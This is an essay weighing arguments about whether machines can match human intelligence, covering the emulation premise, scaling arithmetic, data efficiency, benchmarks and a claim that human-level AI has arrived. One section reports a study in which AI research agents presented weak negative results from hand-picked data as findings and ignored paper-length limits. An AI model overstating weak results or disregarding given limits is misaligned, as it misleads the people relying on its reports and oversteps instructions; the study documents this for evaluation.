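A program that can't predict whether a family will be evicted may still be excellent at arithmetic, law or chess. Predicting people is different from matching their abilities, so knowing whether human thought can be reduced to linear algebra wouldn't directly settle how intelligent machines can be.

If human thought is reducible to linear maps and nonlinearities, machines can in principle do everything people do, though we can't infer from this when they will. People often also conclude that if thought isn't reducible in this way, machines won't be able to do everything people do, but that conclusion needs a further premise, which people seldom state.

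### If human thought is reducible

If the approximation claim is true, then for any person there is a function that gives much the same responses as she would to the same history of inputs. A computer that ran this function fast enough could do what she can do, whether she is a chemist, a judge or a novelist, given a suitable body for physical tasks. A machine with human abilities would therefore be possible in principle.

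Van Rooij and colleagues accept that such a function exists but deny that engineers can build human-like machines in the foreseeable future, because they think nobody can find the function in a feasible amount of time. The two views are consistent. The function might also be too large to run, and current designs might lack something it needs, such as weights that keep changing with experience.

Measurements of small language models show how far apart possibility and practicality can be. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examines Pythia, a family of open models. Its measure is the loss, which is the average negative log-likelihood of the next word fragment, the same kind of score that Binz and colleagues used for Centaur. Among fully trained models of different sizes, the loss L falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

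L ∝ N^(−0.1)

Halving the loss therefore takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many parameters. A model with 410 million parameters would need about 420 billion. Halving the loss three times would take about a billion times the original number of parameters.

A trend in small models can't be reliably extended that far, and better data or training methods could change it. No one knows what loss would correspond to human ability. But the arithmetic shows that ever larger networks could keep getting closer to a function without reaching it on any realistic budget. If human thought is reducible, Lucas and Penrose are wrong that no program can match a mathematician, but we still have no reason to expect human-level machines by a particular date.

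### If human thought is not reducible

Machines might match people's abilities even if no function reproduces the way people respond. To rule this out, one must also assume that a machine can be generally intelligent only if it emulates a person. We can call this the emulation premise.

In chess, a program can be worse at imitating human players and still play much better. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues described Maia, a program trained to predict the moves of ordinary players in online games. Maia chose the same move as the player about half the time. Stockfish, which no human can beat, matched the players' moves less often, mainly because it finds better ones.

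Lucas and Penrose claim that people can recognise mathematical truths that no program can. If thought is irreducible in this way, even a program that works differently from a person couldn't recognise those truths, so their argument doesn't need the emulation premise. But in most work, such as translating a contract or designing a bridge, other people judge the result, and more than one procedure can produce a good one.

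### Whether a machine has to emulate a person

Landgrebe and Smith make the emulation premise the second step of their argument against artificial general intelligence. One reason to believe it is that the human brain is the only known thing with human-level general intelligence. That is a good reason to study the brain, and perhaps to copy it, but a single example can't show that there is no other way to produce such intelligence.

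A better reason is that many human tasks involve other people. A teacher has to anticipate how a pupil will misunderstand fractions, and a negotiator has to guess what the other side will accept. A machine that did these jobs would need some model of people. It would not need to emulate them, though, since a teacher can anticipate a pupil's mistakes without being able to reproduce the pupil's thoughts.

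Park (2026), in *Position*, argues for copying one part of the brain's design. Psychologists distinguish explicit memory, which holds facts and events and can form after a single experience, from implicit memory, which holds skills and habits and builds up through repetition. Explicit memory depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. One part of the hippocampus gives similar events distinct codes so they aren't confused. Another part can restore a whole memory from a fragment, as when the word "summer" brings back a beach, the sound of waves and the smell of the breeze.

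Training a language model resembles forming habits. It changes the weights a little at a time, over a huge number of examples, in response to errors. Park argues that long-term planning, symbolic reasoning and monitoring one's own thinking rely on explicit memory, so they can't come from this kind of learning alone. In one of Park's examples, a person works out 17 × 6 by understanding numbers and multiplication, while a language model writes similar steps and arrives at 102 much as an abacus would, by following rules without understanding them.

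An abacus gives the right answer, so the example concerns understanding more than capability. The claim about symbolic reasoning also fits poorly with the symbolic mechanisms that researchers found in Llama 3, which came from ordinary training. Park's argument is more convincing about memory over weeks or months. A model can use a name that appeared once in the text it is reading, but it loses the name when that text is gone, unless another part of the system has stored it. Even so, Park is asking engineers to build an artificial memory with certain functions, and if they can do that, they don't need to emulate a person.

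Page (2026) goes further in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, arguing that machine intelligence should draw on the functions that brains perform, not on their neural design. He proposes six functions that every adaptive system needs: regulating its energy, selecting what to attend to, judging what is good or bad for it, locating itself and other things, distinguishing itself from its surroundings, and adjusting to experience. He finds versions of them in amoebae, which have no neurons, as well as in fish, insects and mammals.

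Page presents this as a working hypothesis, and an amoeba following a chemical may not be doing the same computation as a mammal paying attention. His biological examples are all living things, so they can't show that silicon would suffice. His list concerns survival, but a machine may not need to survive on its own to be useful. Still, if what matters is a set of functions that evolution has implemented in very different ways, the emulation premise is false.

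The history of language models gives limited support to the premise that machines have to emulate a person. The most general machines so far were first trained to imitate human writing, and nobody has built anything comparably general without that step. But developers then train these models to give answers that are correct or that people prefer, and these often differ from what a typical writer would have written. So machines may need to learn a great deal from people, but this evidence doesn't show that they have to emulate one.

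### "Only matrix multiplication"

A different argument skips the question of how machines compare with people and says that a system doing only matrix multiplication can't think at all. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine this and related arguments. They use "deflationism" for the view that all descriptions of language models in mental terms are mistaken, and "inflationism" for the view that at least some are appropriate. They defend a cautious form of inflationism. (Two of the four work for Google, which sells language models.)

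In their analysis, a mechanical explanation makes a mental one superfluous only if accepting one requires rejecting the other and the mechanical one is better.

It is hard to show that explaining a machine's output by matrix multiplication conflicts with explaining it by reasoning. Suppose a woman walks to the kitchen because she wants a glass of water. Signals from her neurons also made her leg muscles contract. Most people accept both explanations, because they describe the same event at different levels. Someone who says that matrix multiplication rules out reasoning must therefore either say that nerve signals rule out wanting water, or explain why the levels conflict only in machines. Some philosophers think the levels do conflict in people, since the nerve signals seem sufficient to move the legs, but if they are right, the problem applies to people as much as to machines.

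The mechanical explanation also predicts very little. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the Sally-Anne task, which tests whether someone can keep track of another person's false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look when she returns. A model that answers "in the basket" may have a general ability to work out what people believe, or it may have picked up a superficial pattern from the many printed versions of the story. These hypotheses predict different performance on unfamiliar stories, but both are compatible with the fact that the model multiplies matrices.

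A trained network that translates French performs the same matrix multiplications as an untrained network of the same design that produces gibberish, but with different weights. The fact that both multiply matrices therefore can't explain why the trained one can translate, and it can't show that any task will always be beyond the untrained one.

The phrase "just predicting the next word" has the same weakness. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls it an accurate description of the mechanism that misleads when people treat it as a complete account. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and predicting the end of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical one. A model might fail to learn arithmetic or logic from such examples, but the training goal doesn't prevent it from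 learning them.

### "Only electrochemistry"

When programmers say their systems are just linear algebra, the popular reply is that brains do nothing but electrochemistry. Romero quotes the biologist Michael Levin, who answers them with "you're just chemistry". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the programmers' reasoning a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must be like its parts. Brains run partly on norepinephrine, but nobody infers that people can think only about chemistry.

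The simplicity of a machine's parts doesn't prove that the machine can't think. If it did, people couldn't think either, since the brain's parts do only chemistry. But this comparison doesn't show that any machine thinks or will match people at anything, because many things made of simple parts don't think. Whether a machine can think depends on how its parts are arranged and what that arrangement can do.

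The reply also fails against people who say that the chemistry itself matters. Searle thought that brains produce understanding through their particular biology, and Chirimuuta thinks that the brain's efficiency depends on that biology. Both can accept that brains are "only" electrochemistry and add that computers lack it.

People who say a model is "only matrix multiplication" are right to look for other explanations of impressive output. If a model writes that it is in pain, the many descriptions of pain in its training text plausibly explain the sentence completely. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that in such cases the mechanical explanation, here based on training data, competes with the mental one. They urge much more caution about consciousness than about belief. Some philosophers define belief simply as an internal state that represents something as true and suitably affects what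 the system does.

A better way to be sceptical about a model's abilities is to change the task and see whether the model still succeeds. A model that relies on memorised answers usually won't, and language models have failed tests of this kind. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have still given this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died instead.

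Grzankowski and colleagues warn against concluding too much from such errors, because people make similar ones. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's. Some failures also have a technical cause. Models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a pattern of failures on altered tasks is much stronger evidence of this than the fact that the model multiplies matrices.

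### Skill on tests and success at research

High scores on standard tests can also come from memorised answers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a 2019 argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce in a model with enough training data, rather than intelligence. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a person's high score in mathematics is some evidence of their other abilities. The same score from a pocket calculator would not be, and we have to check whether a language model that scores well on one kind of test also does well on others.

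Chollet designed a benchmark to be hard to solve through extensive training alone. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o, a leading language model of 2024, solved about 5% of the puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, reached 87.5% using a very large amount of computing. It had trained on some of the public puzzles, but not on those in the test. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

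These results weaken the view that networks can only repeat patterns from their training data. They don't contradict Lucas's argument, which doesn't limit how many competition problems a machine can solve. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that better scores don't show that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't test all of those requirements.

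Benchmarks rarely test whether an AI can judge what to do when nobody has defined success in advance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet published. They gave each question to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task by itself. The agent had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for the model, extra computing for experiments, and internet access, but it couldn't look up the answer because the answer wasn't public. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

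The agents, which ran on Anthropic's model Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the research was poor. The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

| Stage | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | Proposed directions much like those of the original researchers |
| Testing them | Used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then reported weak negative results as findings |
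| Changing course | Gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach |
| Using criticism | Added caveats when automated reviewers found faults in the design |
| Managing resources | Left over half the credit for the model unspent |
| Following instructions | Ignored limits on the length of the paper |

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But the study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Anonymous review also has problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only those that get in.

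The engineering counts against the view that networks can't handle long sequences of structured symbols, since computer code is made up almost entirely of them. The failures fit Dreyfus's claim that programs lack a sense of what matters in a situation. They also fit Byrnes's worry about frozen weights, because a model with fixed weights can't learn from months of work on a question the way researchers do. The study didn't test either explanation, though. Two rejected papers also can't support Landgrebe and Smith's much stronger claim that no machine will ever manage open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, and the results could soon change these conclusions.

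### How much data machines need

People also learn from far less data than language models do. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), which reports on a competition to train models on a child's amount of language, says that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. *the sample efficiency black hole*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's website, puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read. At 1.3 tokens per word, the figures compare as follows:

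| Learner | Words | Multiple of the child's amount |
|---|---|---|
| Child by age 13 | 100 million | 1 |
| Pythia models | 230 billion | 2,300 |
| Model trained on 10 trillion tokens | 7.7 trillion | 77,000 |
| Model trained on 100 trillion tokens | 77 trillion | 770,000 |

Suri and McClelland's estimate of a hundred thousand times a lifetime's data is therefore plausible for the largest models. The comparison is a little unfair, because those models also learn about law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no child does. The Pythia models, however, don't have such broad knowledge. *Reading Without a Reader* tested how well they could tell a grammatical sentence from a nearly identical ungrammatical one. After training on 2,300 times as much language as a child receives, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly 74% of the time and the 410-million-parameter model 80%, where guessing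 would give about 50%.

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) suggests that children may need less language than language models do because they already have some concepts, because they also see, hear and touch what people are talking about, and because other people respond to them. The second explanation is popular, since a child's eyes take in a huge amount of information. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that people born blind are just as intelligent as sighted people, even though, by the commenter's rough estimate, over 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain is visual. Sight may help with learning some words, but abundant visual data can't be what makes human intelligence possible.

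McClelland said in his Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute interview that nobody knows how to build learning rules that use experience as quickly and effectively as the brain does. This gap in learning efficiency is evidence that present training methods do not capture how people learn, but it does not count against the approximation claim, which concerns whether a suitable function exists, not how much data it takes to find it.

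Whether the gap limits capability depends on the task. Developers can collect trillions of words about common subjects and need to do so only once. Far less text is available about a company's new product or a research question that nobody has studied, so a machine has to learn quickly from the little information it is given or work without that knowledge.

### Whether human-level intelligence has already arrived

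In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in fields from philosophy to data science, argue that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. A university news article by Johnson describes their standard as competence across many fields, with real depth in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no person has either. They also don't require a human way of thinking, because the human brain is only one possible design, and this amounts to rejecting the emulation premise.

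They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is holding an adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as winning olympiad medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is making revolutionary discoveries, which very few people do. They think the best models have reached the first two levels, and that we would call a person intelligent on much weaker evidence.

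Philosophers and other readers disagreed in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, used a lookup table like Block's to argue that intelligence is not just a matter of behaviour. He added that it isn't biased to treat machines differently from people. We can usually recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but we should look harder if we know someone has been making convincing imitations. Similarly, he thinks that how a computer came to give its answers is relevant to judging whether they show intelligence.

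Maudlin is right that we should use everything we know about a system. When we judge capability, however, a system's inner workings matter mainly as evidence of whether it will succeed at tasks we haven't tried. A process that succeeds at new tasks is capable even if it is nothing like human thought.

Another reader, Daniel Story, noticed that the comment starts from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. But when it discusses machines without bodies, it treats controlling movement as irrelevant and the demand for a body as bias towards humans. Under the original definition, controlling movement might count as a cognitive task. Whether the models qualify as intelligent therefore depends partly on which tasks are included, though Story's objection doesn't show that they are unintelligent.

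Will Conner suggested that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations, which models rarely do unless someone asks. Chen and colleagues compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which would be intelligent even if it only answered questions. That is a fair reply about the meaning of "intelligence", but it is less helpful to someone who wants a task done over several weeks, because the worker must set many smaller goals and abandon those that turn out badly. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did set such goals, but poorly.

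On data efficiency, Chen and colleagues write that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who needed one. This is true of chess, whose rules don't change, but in a job where the rules change every year, the slower learner would never catch up.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object to comparing machines with individuals because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. No single person could build an airliner or run a hospital. This standard is much higher than the one Chen and colleagues use, and a machine could match any individual engineer and still fall short of it. But machines can also work in groups and use what people have written, so the objection doesn't show that they can't meet it.

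The rejected research papers count against the claim that the models perform at expert level in general. A person with a doctorate in machine learning is expected to solve difficult problems and to recognise when a result is too weak to publish. The agents could do much of the problem-solving, but they failed to recognise weak results even after dozens of rounds of automated criticism. This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues by their own standard, since most people couldn't write a publishable paper on machine learning either.
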